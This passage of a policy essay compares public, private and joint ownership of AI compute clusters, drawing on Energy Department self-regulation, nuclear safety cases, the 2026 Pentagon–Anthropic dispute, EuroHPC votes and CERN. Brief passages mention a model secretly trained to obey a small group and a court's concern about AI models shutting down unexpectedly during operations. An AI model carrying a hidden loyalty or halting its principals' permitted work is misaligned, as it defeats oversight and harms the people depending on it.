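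The regulators were more optimistic about external regulation than the department. In *External Regulation of DOE Facilities*, NRC chairman Dicus (1999) testified that the trial sites would need few changes and that the department had overestimated the transition's cost. But the NRC had its smallest staff in twenty years, and she did not ask for the work and would accept it only if Congress paid for it.

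Congress tried again by ordering the Department of Energy to write a plan for moving the ten laboratories that do mainly civilian science to outside regulation. GAO's *Department of Energy* (2002) found that the laboratories' contractors supported the move, provided that the department cut back its own inspections. The plan arrived a month late, and a congressional committee called it "grossly inadequate".

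GAO's *Department of Energy* (2003) then estimated how outside regulation would change running costs. The laboratories spent about $145 million a year on health and safety. Outside regulation could cut that by up to $41 million if the department also copied NASA's lighter oversight of its Jet Propulsion Laboratory, or raise it by about $5 million if the department kept all its own checks. The NRC and OSHA would together need another $6.9 million, so the net effect would range from a saving of about $34 million a year to an extra cost of about $12 million, excluding the one-off expense of bringing old buildings up to standard.

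On these figures, cost does not seem to have been a good reason to reject outside regulation of the science laboratories, though it might have been for the weapons plants. A better explanation is that the department controlled the trials, the cost estimates and the plan, and would have lost power and staff if the reform had succeeded. Three successive Secretaries each changed the department's position, and no other agency was determined enough to force the reform through Congress.

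Publicly owned sites can have outside safety regulators. NASA owns the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, but outside agencies regulate its safety. The Energy Department was the only federal agency whose sites were largely exempt from both the NRC and OSHA. GAO also found that Britain, France, Switzerland and Belgium relied on outside regulators for comparable science laboratories. Britain hired contractors to run its two nuclear weapons research sites, then moved much of the sites' oversight to outside regulators within two years. British officials said that safety improved and workers felt freer to raise concerns.

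Parts of the department's record were better. OSHA simulated inspections at the department's laboratories and found only slightly more problems than the national average. The NRC thought the department's nuclear rules, when followed, gave roughly the same protection as its own.

### The same powers in 2026

The department has recently used its power of self-regulation to speed up reactor construction. In May 2025 President Trump told it to approve at least three experimental reactors, with the goal of having them running by 4 July 2026. Private companies are building them, some outside the national laboratories, but the department oversees their safety instead of the NRC.

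According to NPR's *The Trump administration has secretly rewritten nuclear safety rules* (2026), officials cut more than 750 pages from the safety orders that apply to these reactors, leaving about a third of the original length. They shared the new versions with the companies but not with the public. They also replaced seven security directives, totalling over 500 pages, with one 23-page order. The department dropped a rule that reactors keep radiation as far below the legal limit as reasonably achievable, and a requirement to make one engineer responsible for each critical safety system.

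The department said it had removed only unnecessary burdens, and some outside experts agreed that people had applied the radiation rule too strictly. Page counts are also a crude measure of safety. But the former NRC chairman Christopher Hanson criticised the secrecy and pointed out that vaguer rules can be harder for companies to follow. NPR (2026) later reported that the department had published the orders.

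Officials could do this quietly because the department must publish proposed changes to formal regulations but can change its orders without public notice. Most safety rules on public AI clusters are also internal policies or contract terms, so the owner could relax them just as quietly unless a law prevents it.

The outside safety board has meanwhile grown weaker. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025) reported that only two of its five seats were filled in August 2025, and Shetty's *U.S. Weapons Complex Safety Board at Risk* (2025) reported that it had one member by late October. The Spokesman-Review explained that the board could no longer issue formal recommendations after a year with fewer than three members. Neugeboren's *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* (2026) reported that in the summer of 2026 the chair complained to Congress that the board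 lacked access to unredacted reports, schedules of very hazardous work and operational databases. An advisory body for AI clusters could be weakened in the same way, because a government that dislikes its advice can leave its seats empty.

### When profit erodes safety

Private owners with an outside regulator have had serious failures too. In late 2001, staff at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio to shut down for an inspection by the end of the year. Its owner, FirstEnergy, argued for a delay, and the NRC let the reactor run until February. Workers then discovered that acid had eaten through the steel of the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the pressure. The NRC's inspector general concluded that a wish to spare the company money had strongly influenced the decision to wait. The NRC fined FirstEnergy $5.45 million in 2005.

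Southern Water, a private utility in England, illegally released sewage nearly seven thousand times between 2010 and 2015. It also misreported its performance to its regulators. A court fined it £90 million in 2021. The company could hide the problem for years partly because it was responsible for testing its own waste water, much as AI developers test their own models.

Profit can also make an owner more careful. In *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety*, Hausman (2014) studied the sale of about half of America's commercial reactors from traditional utilities to independent power producers, starting in the late 1990s. She compared changes in safety at the reactors that were sold with changes over the same years at those that were not. Several measures of safety improved after the sales, although some politicians had feared that the new owners would neglect safety. The reactors that were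 sold also generated more electricity.

The utilities that sold the reactors were mostly private companies too, so this is not evidence that private owners are safer than public ones. The sales changed how the owners made money. Regulators had set the utilities' prices so that they earned a return on their investment however well a reactor ran, while the new owners sold power at market prices and lost income whenever a reactor stopped. Hausman (2014) argues in a shorter article, *Despite previous worries, evidence suggests that nuclear safety is no worse*, that this gave managers a reason to prevent incidents. The sales also left large specialist operators running more of the reactors, so experience may explain some of the improvement.

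The NRC regulated both groups of reactors throughout, so the study cannot show how the profit motive would affect safety without an outside regulator. A few years of data can also reveal little about the risk of a rare disaster. An owner who loses money from every small fault has a good reason to prevent small faults, but may still spend too little on preventing an accident so large that other people would bear most of the cost.

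### Which findings apply to AI clusters

How well these cases apply to AI compute depends on whether inspectors can measure the harm and whether an outside regulator exists and can fine the owner.

| Case | Can inspectors measure the harm? | Is there an outside regulator? | Can it fine the owner? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power, water and hospitals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Weapons sites before 1984 | Partly, but secrecy hid much of it | Hardly any | No |
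| Commercial reactors | Small incidents yes, the risk of disaster poorly | Yes | Yes |
| AI cluster at a US national laboratory | Security partly, dangerous models poorly | Not for AI safety | No |
| Public AI cluster in the EU | Security partly, dangerous models poorly | Yes, for providers of large general-purpose models | Yes, if it is the provider |
| Frontier company in California | Security partly, dangerous models poorly | Yes, mainly for disclosure | Yes |

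Konisky and Teodoro's results apply least well to an American national laboratory. They compare how often owners break a rule, but no outside AI safety rule applies to the laboratory, and states can seldom impose one on a federal site. A laboratory could therefore have a perfect compliance record only because it has no rules to break. The Energy Department's weapons sites are a much better guide, because the department also owns the largest American public machines for AI. The department's self-regulation there failed when production was urgent and the work was secret, and a government project to build a frontier model could be both urgent and secret.

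The results are more useful in Europe, where the AI Act can cover both public bodies and companies. They suggest that public developers might miss slightly more deadlines and reports, and that regulators might be slower to fine them. A lenient regulator could more easily excuse a weak safety test than a dirty water sample, because pollution is measured in agreed units and there are none for the danger of a model. An inspector could most objectively check the amount of compute in a training run, the date of an incident report and whether two people have to approve access to the weights, so rules about these would be the hardest for either kind of owner to evade.

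Fines are weak against a public AI developer for the same reason they are weak against a city. If the European Commission fined a public university over a general-purpose model, the money would come out of teaching and research. For other kinds of AI system, the EU AI Act lets each member state decide how far to fine its own public bodies.

On security, the libertarian Cato Institute similarly complains that the US government can fine companies heavily for losing personal data, while federal agencies have lost huge amounts of sensitive data with little effect on the careers of those responsible. Cato is giving an opinion and does not count cases, but the same imbalance could apply to stolen model weights.

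When a contractor runs a public machine, the government can at least fine the contractor. In 2007 the Energy Department proposed a $3 million penalty against the University of California, which had managed Los Alamos, after police found the laboratory's classified documents in a trailer home. Losing the contract would be a bigger threat. But the department decides whether to punish its contractor, and it may not want to publicise a failure at its own site or delay a project it needs. An outside regulator with the power to fine the operator and suspend its computing work would not have that conflict of interest.

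Europe's regulator for large models, the European Commission, is separate from the developers it oversees, but it has part of the AEC's conflict of interest. It enforces the AI Act's duties on general-purpose models, but it also helps pay for EuroHPC's machines and sponsors a competition to train a large model on them. If the winning model did badly in a safety test, the Commission would have to decide whether to restrict a project it had promoted. The Commission is more constrained than the AEC was in regulating its own sites, because the AI Act is a published law and European courts can review the Commission's decisions. Moving enforcement of the model rules to a separate agency would remove the conflict, as the creation of the NRC did for American commercial reactors in 1975.

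## If a single state owned the most powerful clusters

No government appears to own a cluster that could train a frontier model. One that did would both build a powerful technology and regulate it, as the Atomic Energy Commission once did. Supporters of state ownership think this would still be safer than letting several companies race each other. Opponents think a state would race at least as hard and that fewer people could stop it.

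### How much the state would own

*The National Security Case for Public AI* (Sitaraman and Pascal, 2024) proposes that the US government build and run its own data centres and models alongside private ones, and regulate the private industry like a utility. Others expect or want a single national project. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the US government would start one by 2027 or 2028, because "no startup can handle superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. Later that year, a congressional commission on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. The commission mainly wanted the US to build AGI before China did.

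Sitaraman and Pascal's plan would add a developer and leave the companies competing. Arguments about ending the race therefore apply only to a project that absorbed or closed the companies.

A government can also take partial control of a company. In 2025 the US government acquired about 10% of the chipmaker Intel, without a board seat. That year it also acquired a "golden share" in US Steel that lets it veto certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters. The golden share probably gives it more control than the Intel stake does. A similar share in an AI developer could include a veto over large training runs or releases. The research group Convergence Analysis argued in 2024 that the United States would probably gain such powers gradually, without taking over the laboratories, a process it called soft nationalisation. Joel Dodge, writing for the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, argues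 that the executive branch could create a public cloud through the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

### Why ownership might make safety easier

Having fewer developers means fewer chances for one of them to make a terrible mistake. Suppose, using invented figures, that each of five developers has a 5% chance a year of losing control of a catastrophic model, independently of the others. The chance that at least one does so is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. A single project would be safer as long as its own annual risk stayed below 23%. Developers copy each other's methods and make some of the same mistakes, so the real benefit of having a single project would be smaller.

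*Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the Oxford research organisation Forethought, accepts that merging Western developers into one project would reduce racing between them, but possibly not by much. Teams inside one project can race each other, and regulation could slow several companies down without merging them. A merger would also remove competitors' incentives to look for faults in each other's models and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible.

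Sitaraman and Pascal put more weight on the absence of investors. They argue that commercial incentives push companies to release models "without sufficient testing or controls", and that companies spend too little on safety research because its benefits go to everyone, not only to the company that pays for it. A government could pay for such research without expecting a return.

Lockwood, who worked on government supercomputers before joining the AI industry, answers Sitaraman and Pascal's paper almost line by line in *A critique of the call for public AI*. He points out that private investors funded the safety-minded start-ups that the paper cites as a sign of the industry's failings. He also thinks a superintelligence would cost too much to run for anyone to offer it to the public as soon as it worked. OpenAI's conduct in 2026 partly supports both sides. It released GPT-6 Astra soon after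 a slowdown over the model's hacking ability, but later shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

A state can also stop its own project by giving an order. In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme without having to win a vote in Congress or a court case, and the government destroyed its stockpile over the next few years. But his advisers thought that germ weapons added little to nuclear ones. A president who expected an AI model to decide a war would find it much harder to give the same order. This power does not require ownership, since a legislature could also let an official halt a private training run.

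Sitaraman and Pascal want public employees to be the first to encounter a model's unexpected and dangerous abilities. They expect this to happen in a closed, classified government facility, and they trust the government's long experience of guarding nuclear weapons and disease samples. A state project could also use secret intelligence about who was trying to steal its models, without officials first having to decide how much to tell a company.

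Lockwood replies that the sites where companies train frontier models are at least as secure as classified data centres. That probably overstated the companies' security, since Anthropic was still aiming for roughly SL3 on RAND's scale in 2025. He is more persuasive in arguing that the government's record with dangerous materials looks good partly because the law keeps competitors out. Forethought thinks a single project would probably have stronger security but would also attract heavier and earlier attacks. It sees no reason in principle why the government could not protect several companies equally well.

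Lockwood's main objection is that a government could not hire the people it would need, because matching industry salaries would mean paying some staff more than the president. He also asks what would happen to a public cluster when Congress failed to pass a budget. In October 2025, about three weeks into a federal shutdown, the National Nuclear Security Administration sent home around 1,400 employees. Contractors kept the weapons laboratories running, which fits Lockwood's view that the government does this kind of work best through partners. A short-staffed AI project might advance more slowly, which some supporters would welcome, but it would also have fewer people who could recognise a dangerous result.

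### Why ownership might make safety harder

A national project would still have foreign rivals. Forethought reasons that a country with a long lead can pause before the most dangerous stage of development without being overtaken, so merging the American developers might help if it lengthened the lead. Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025 are consistent with OpenAI having 12.5% of the world's AI chips and the five best-equipped developers together having 45%. On those figures, a merger would give one project 3.6 times OpenAI's computing power. That equals about thirteen months of growth at the rate of the largest AI site, which has doubled every seven months since 2024. The project would get this boost only once, and much of the computing power is busy serving customers.

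China might respond by merging its own developers and trying harder to steal American models, which could cancel the gain. The government might also find it politically difficult to pause a project it had justified as a way to beat China. Forethought's best argument against its own position is that China may not have enough chips to speed up as much as the United States would.

The Manhattan Project continued after its original justification was gone. Many of its physicists joined because they feared a German atomic bomb. By late 1944 Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near building one, but Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left Los Alamos for that reason.

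Secrecy also kept critics from being heard. In July 1945 about seventy scientists on the project signed a petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan without first publishing surrender terms and giving it a chance to accept them. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, delayed the petition, and it never reached Truman. An AI project could silence its critics in the same way. Forethought expects a merger to leave "fewer actors with the technical expertise and incentives to expose malpractice".

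Sitaraman and Pascal answer that public officials are democratically accountable through political appointees who report to the president, oversight by Congress and scrutiny in the press. They acknowledge the government's history of unlawful surveillance and want independent oversight and strict privacy rules. Those checks would be better than a company's promise, but they depend on information that a secret project would withhold, especially from the press. The state could also relax its rules under pressure, as the Energy Department did when it regulated its own weapons plants.

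Forethought worries most about the concentration of power. A single project would have no Western competitor with similar systems, and less reason to sell access to outsiders. It would also work closely with the president. If a small group inside it secretly trained a model to obey them, few independent experts could notice. Forethought thinks this could lead to a coup or even a permanent dictatorship. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* also suggests that the first project to build AGI could become a world government in practice without anyone planning it.

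A better-designed project might avoid some of this. For example, the state could do only the initial training and safety testing, then share slightly less advanced models with many companies, which would adapt and sell them. Forethought also suggests requiring the leading developer to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute (compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms) of its best one. Several governments could also share control, an option that Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explores.

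A powerful project could abandon these rules once they became inconvenient. A company with competitors has to keep selling good products to survive, whereas a monopoly would share access only because a policy required it. Supporters of state ownership can fairly reply that one company might also pull far ahead of the others, and that voters cannot remove its chief executive.

Forethought guesses that merging AI projects into one would be "probably net bad", but it is very uncertain. It puts the chance of disaster from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend, below 10%. Someone who thought that chance was much higher, and expected a merger to reduce it, could accept Forethought's account of power and still want a single project.

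### What the Pentagon asked of Anthropic

A 2026 dispute showed what one government wanted from an AI supplier with its own safety rules. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the terms for the Defense Department, which the government now calls the Department of War. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not see how the department used the model, so it had no technical means of enforcing these bans.

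In autumn 2025 the department demanded the right to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human control, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do with data about Americans. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. The supply chain risk designation is intended for suppliers that might spy on or sabotage the military.

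Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the designation and barred defence contractors from doing any business with the company.

The department had a serious argument that elected officials, not a supplier, should decide how the military fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from a pro-Trump think tank, objected to a vital supplier keeping "control over lawful military uses of its technology". According to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*, the department's spokesman said it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's two bans would have barely restricted the department, and the main disagreement was about who could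 set limits. A limit to "lawful" uses is weaker than it sounds, because no American statute bans autonomous weapons and the main restrictions are in a directive that the department can rewrite.

Hegseth designated Anthropic under two laws, and the courts have reached opposite conclusions about the designations. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one of them, along with the government-wide ban and the order to contractors. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it. She also pointed out that the department had kept negotiating with a company it called a potential saboteur.

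Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that a court in Washington upheld the other designation two to one on 25 September. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. Judge Neomi Rao had called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. But the government had conceded in the San Francisco case that Claude was no riskier in this respect than any other such model.

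On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full Washington court to rehear the case. It objected that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to the petition quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not yet decided by 20 November, when Morse wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that it would probably agree to a rehearing. Until it decides, the department can keep Anthropic out of the contracts that the surviving designation covers.

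Sitaraman and Pascal warned in 2024 that a supplier might withhold services over a political difference, and Lockwood asked when a major technology firm had ever done so. The dispute only partly supports the warning. Anthropic refused two uses, but it offered to help the department move to another supplier, and the government ended the relationship. A commentary in Fortune (2026) suggested government-led model development as one response, since Americans "build our own ships". But private shipyards build the US Navy's ships, so the comparison supports contracting at least as well as public ownership.

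State ownership would have removed the party that objected. A government scientist who raised the same concerns as part of the job could not have brought Anthropic's free-speech claim, because the Supreme Court held in *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006) that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties. Outside experts would also have been scarcer. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief supporting the company from employees of OpenAI and Google, who would have had much more trouble speaking up if they had all worked for one secret project. But the dispute involved a single administration and concerned the use of finished models, so it is weak evidence about whether a state would test a model properly or halt a dangerous training run.

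### China's state-owned compute

China has a lot of state-owned compute, but private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek have trained most of its best-known models. Central and local governments fund supercomputing centres like the one in Tianjin. The state-controlled telephone companies China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom build large AI data centres and rent out capacity. Vanderbilt Law School's *VPA Releases New Paper on the Global Rise of Public Artificial Intelligence* lists four approaches to public AI, including "state-corporate fusion", which describes China well.

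China's main rules for AI models apply regardless of who owns the computers. Since August 2023, anyone who offers generative AI to the Chinese public has had to follow the same national measures. If the service could influence public opinion, the provider must carry out a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China. The state-owned companies China Mobile and China Telecom have registered models, as private companies do.

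A 2024 technical standard describes the assessment. The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90% of a sample of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse. Most of the 31 risks on the standard's list concern political content, discrimination, business ethics or personal rights. The standard mentions biological weapons and self-replicating AI only as longer-term dangers that providers should keep in mind.

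These measures exempt companies and research institutes that do not offer their models to the public. They would therefore not cover a model that a defence agency trained at the Tianjin centre for its own use, and neither would the EU's AI Act.

The Chinese government can also stop private companies without owning them. In July 2021, regulators ordered app stores to remove the ride-hailing service Didi, days after the company sold shares in New York. State ownership would add little to that power. It might even make enforcement harder, because the regulator and the state-owned companies both answer to the Communist Party, and no independent court or newspaper can make the party enforce a rule against itself.

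### American bills that would increase public control

In September 2025 senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers to submit models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP to an Energy Department testing programme before releasing them. Developers that did not comply would be fined at least $1 million a day. The department would also have to draw up options for managing superintelligence, including nationalisation.

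The bill would give a public body the power to hold back a private model, which none of the state laws does. But the Energy Department is an awkward choice of tester because it has its own large AI machines. If it ever built a frontier model, it would be testing both its own model and its competitors' models. A separate agency could use the department's weapons specialists without that conflict.

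Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went further in September 2026 with the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason, a libertarian magazine, reported in November that the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. The magazine objected that the bill's definitions would make some of today's AI illegal. Congress has passed neither bill. A ban that applied only to companies would still let the government build the same systems, so a law meant to prevent superintelligence would have to bind federal agencies too.

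### When a state owner would be safer

A state project would be safer with a regulator outside the department that ran it. The regulator would need the legal power to stop a training run and staff with security clearances. To bypass it, a president would have to overrule it on the record or persuade Congress to change the law. Without such a regulator, the people who had promised to deliver a model would also decide whether it was safe.

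A state's lead over its nearest rival would also affect how long it could spend on safety testing. If testing and fixing a new model took four months, a country with a twelve-month lead would still be eight months ahead afterward, but one with a three-month lead would be a month behind. Leading Chinese models trail the American ones by months, not years, so an American project would probably come under pressure to cut its tests short. The pressure is greatest when leaders believe that second place means defeat. Nixon could give up biological weapons, even though the Soviet Union secretly kept developing them, because he had nuclear weapons to fall back on.

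A legislature also has to know what it is paying for. During the Second World War, Harry Truman led a Senate committee that investigated waste in military spending. When its inquiries reached the Manhattan Project in 1943, the Secretary of War asked him to stop, and he did. Truman did not learn much about the bomb until he became president in April 1945.

Congress then tried to keep itself better informed. The 1946 law that created the Atomic Energy Commission also created a joint committee of the House and Senate, which the commission had to keep "fully and currently informed". The committee saw far more than Truman had, but its members became enthusiastic supporters of nuclear power, and critics accused it of neglecting safety. Congress abolished it in 1977. A committee overseeing an AI project would need the same access to secret work, its own technical staff and some members with no stake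 in the project's success.

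## Clusters owned jointly by several states or by their users

A government that owns a cluster alone can drop a safety rule as easily as it adopted one. When several governments own the cluster, each change needs votes from governments that don't answer to one another. This makes existing safety rules harder to remove, but it probably also makes it harder to introduce safety tests if the cluster started without them.

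### How EuroHPC divides its votes

The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking says it has had 38 participating states since Switzerland rejoined. Each state has one seat on its Governing Board, and the European Commission has one on behalf of the EU. The 2021 regulation, published on EUR-Lex, requires the board to seek consensus first. If that fails, the board votes, and the Commission casts half of all the votes as a single block. The states share the other half, and how they divide it depends on the decision. The Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026) added the rules for gigafactories.

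| Decision | How the states share their half | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| Access conditions for the EU's share of a supercomputer | Equally among all 38 | Commission plus half of the states |
| Choice of a supercomputer's host | EU members only | Commission plus 55% of those members, with 65% of their population |
| Approving a supplier's bid, or transferring a machine to its host | By payment towards that machine | 75% of all votes |
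| Access conditions for the EU's share of a gigafactory | EU members only | Commission plus 55% of those members, with 65% of their population |
| Decisions about a gigafactory's Public Governance Body | By payment towards that gigafactory | 75% of all votes |

The Commission must approve each of these decisions, so it can veto safety conditions on machines it helps to pay for. Under the 75% rule, any state that provides more than half of the national money also has a veto. If only one country supports a gigafactory, it and the Commission must agree on every decision about the Public Governance Body.

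### A vote on safety tests

Suppose the Commission wanted outside testers to examine any model trained with more than 10^24 FLOP on the EU's share of JUPITER before its developers published it. This would be an access condition, so each state, whether Malta or Germany, would have 50 ÷ 38, or about 1.32%, of the votes. With the Commission's 50% and 19 states in favour, the proposal would get 50 + 19 × (50 ÷ 38) = 75% of the votes and pass. With 18 states it would fail, even if the other 20 were absent, because the board counts the votes of absent members.

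The new rule would cover only half of the machine's time, since Germany controls the rest. A team that disliked the tests could apply to Germany for time on the same chips. The EU's share of EuroHPC's mid-range machines is at most 35%, so a similar rule would cover even less of their time.

The same condition would be harder to adopt for a gigafactory. The Commission would need the support of 15 of the 27 EU members, representing 65% of the EU's population. Germany and France together have about a third of the population, so they could block the condition with the help of a country the size of Belgium.

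An access condition would have some legal force once adopted, because EuroHPC's agreement with each host must include the access conditions and the EU's Court of Justice settles disputes about that agreement. By contrast, the contractor that runs an American national laboratory answers mainly to the department that hired it.

The board also has a chance to refuse projects before they start. It approved the winners of its call for "extreme scale" allocations in November 2026, according to EuroHPC JU's published list of decisions. The year's decisions had reached number 65 by then, so the board does not seem to be deadlocked on routine business.

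EuroHPC's executive director can allocate time for emergencies, and must give direct access to projects the EU considers essential to its security and defence. The director's listed tasks do not include halting a dangerous training run that is already under way. The board could probably add that task by the same majority of the Commission and 19 states, because EuroHPC's statutes let the board assign tasks that no other body has.

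Joint owners can also loosen a rule together. Under the 2021 regulation, the use of EuroHPC's supercomputers was to "focus on civilian applications". The 2026 amendment dropped that phrase, and every national delegation voted for it, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173* (2026). European governments had become keener on defence research, so none had much reason to object. But the change was made in a published law, unlike the US Energy Department's first rewrite of its reactor safety orders.

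Changing that law took six months. The Commission sent its proposal on 15 July 2025, according to the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation amending Regulation (EU) 2021/1173 as regards EuroHPC* (2025), and the Council adopted it on 16 January 2026. The computing power of the world's largest AI site nearly doubles in six months.

### How CERN reviewed its collider

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for joint ownership of an expensive scientific machine. It had 25 member states in 2025. Each sends two delegates to the CERN Council, normally one from the government and one scientist, but has a single vote. The Council decides most questions by simple majority. Countries with higher national incomes pay more but get no extra votes.

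Before CERN switched on the Large Hadron Collider in September 2008, some people feared that its collisions could destroy the Earth by producing microscopic black holes or "strangelets", hypothetical particles that might convert ordinary matter into more of themselves. CERN published a first safety study in 2003, and five physicists, four of them working at CERN, updated it in 2008.

They argued mainly that cosmic rays, fast particles from space, have struck the Earth and other bodies at even higher energies for billions of years without destroying them. A good objection was that a black hole made by a cosmic ray would probably fly straight through the Earth, whereas one made in the collider might move slowly enough to stay. One of the five and a colleague answered in a separate paper that white dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to trap even fast black holes, and such stars still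 exist. A committee of outside scientists that advises the CERN Council then reviewed and endorsed the group's report.

Critics objected that CERN's reviewers came from the field that wanted the collider. The Italian physicist Francesco Calogero had proposed using two teams in 2000, during a similar argument about an American collider. One team would assess the danger as objectively as it could, and a second "red team" would try to prove that the experiment was dangerous. CERN's reviews did not use this approach.

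The philosophers Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg made a subtler criticism. A safety argument might contain a mistake, so the real risk is

P(disaster) = P(disaster | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | argument flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose, with invented figures, that a report puts a risk at one in a billion if its argument is sound, that one such argument in a thousand is flawed, and that the risk is one in 100,000 when the argument is flawed. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 100 million, ten times the figure in the report. Reviewers who share training and assumptions are likely to miss the same mistakes.

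Opponents also went to court, but a judge in Hawaii dismissed one case for lack of jurisdiction, and the European Court of Human Rights refused to issue an emergency order. CERN, like most international organisations, has immunity from national courts, so in practice only its member states could have stopped the collider.

Nine days after the Large Hadron Collider started up, a faulty electrical connection between two magnets caused a large helium leak. CERN had to repair or replace 53 magnets and could not restart for more than a year. The reviews of exotic dangers did not cover this kind of fault, and a jointly owned AI cluster would similarly need engineers as well as experts on catastrophic risk. Its reviewers would also have no equivalent of the physicists' best evidence, which was that cosmic rays had caused similar collisions in nature for billions of years without destroying the Earth.

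### Proposals for a "CERN for AI"

People use the phrase "CERN for AI" for very different plans. In 2023 the researchers Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium that would be the only institution in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would support it jointly and enforce a ban on such work everywhere else. If a state defected, the members would have to detect the breach and agree on a punishment. If the consortium copied CERN's voting rules, a simple majority of members could stop a training run.

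Commission President Ursula von der Leyen described the planned gigafactories in February 2025 as "akin to a CERN for AI". The 2026 amendment to EuroHPC's regulation lets EuroHPC own a share of a gigafactory's computing equipment matching the EU's contribution. But in its tender EuroHPC chose to buy computing time instead, so the consortia will own the machines. That leaves the power to stop a run with the consortia rather than the governments buying time.

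In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) argues that CERN is a poor model for frontier AI. Rival states can work together at CERN because particle physics has few military uses, but a frontier AI project that included both the United States and China would carry too great a risk of espionage.

### An allied partnership led by the United States

Belfield proposes a partnership between the US government, its democratic allies and the leading AI companies. The partnership would buy the newest chips, build a cluster in the United States and train frontier models there. Once it had newer chips, it could sell the old ones to licensed organisations in member countries. American security agencies would protect the site.

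Washington would also decide whether to stop a run. Belfield considers requiring consensus, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by payment, but thinks all three could cause gridlock or leave the US government outvoted. Allies could raise objections and leave if Washington ignored them.

Control over the supply of chips would be the main defence against defection. Manufacturers could sell the most advanced chips to the partnership first, or eventually only to the partnership, so a member that left would struggle to build a rival cluster. The United States could defect more easily because it would already have the computers. Its allies' best response would be to withhold equipment such as ASML's lithography machines, which would slow work on the next cluster without affecting the existing one.

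Belfield ranks the partnership above both private and purely national projects on safety, legitimacy and resistance to misuse, but last on feasibility. The safety ranking depends partly on having several decision-makers, which conflicts with leaving the decisions to Washington. Consultation would still help somewhat, because American officials would have to explain a risky plan to people who could object in their own parliaments.

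### An Intelsat for AGI

Intelsat was an international organisation that built and owned a global network of communications satellites. The American company Comsat held 61% of the votes when Intelsat began in 1964, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 capped any member's vote at 40%. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* presents Intelsat as proof that several countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. But Forethought does not claim that the model is clearly better than CERN's, or that a joint project is the right way to govern AGI.

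Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns the idea into a draft treaty, though it describes the details as "almost certainly off-base". The organisation's nine founding countries would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. It would run data centres in those countries, with half its computing power in the United States, and hire AI companies to develop the models. Governments and investors would own shares in the organisation, and presumably own the chips through it.

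The United States would hold 52% of the shares and the other eight founders 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, and other governments and companies could buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as deploying a model or releasing its weights, would need two-thirds of the votes. If all the shares voted, the United States and the other eight founders would together have 67%, just enough to pass such a decision on their own.

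However, shares owned by companies would carry no votes. If companies bought the whole 23%, only 77% of the shares could vote, and the United States' 52% would give it 67.5% of the votes, enough to pass a major decision alone. Forethought's summary includes a requirement that would prevent this, that two-thirds of the founders also agree, but its draft treaty text omits it.

Halting a training run is not on the list of major decisions, so the American majority could presumably vote to continue one. The other founders could still stop it physically, because the leaders of all nine would have access to kill switches in the data centres. Forethought doesn't specify whether one founder could use a switch alone. If one could, New Zealand, or a hacker who obtained its codes, could stop a run that the other eight supported.

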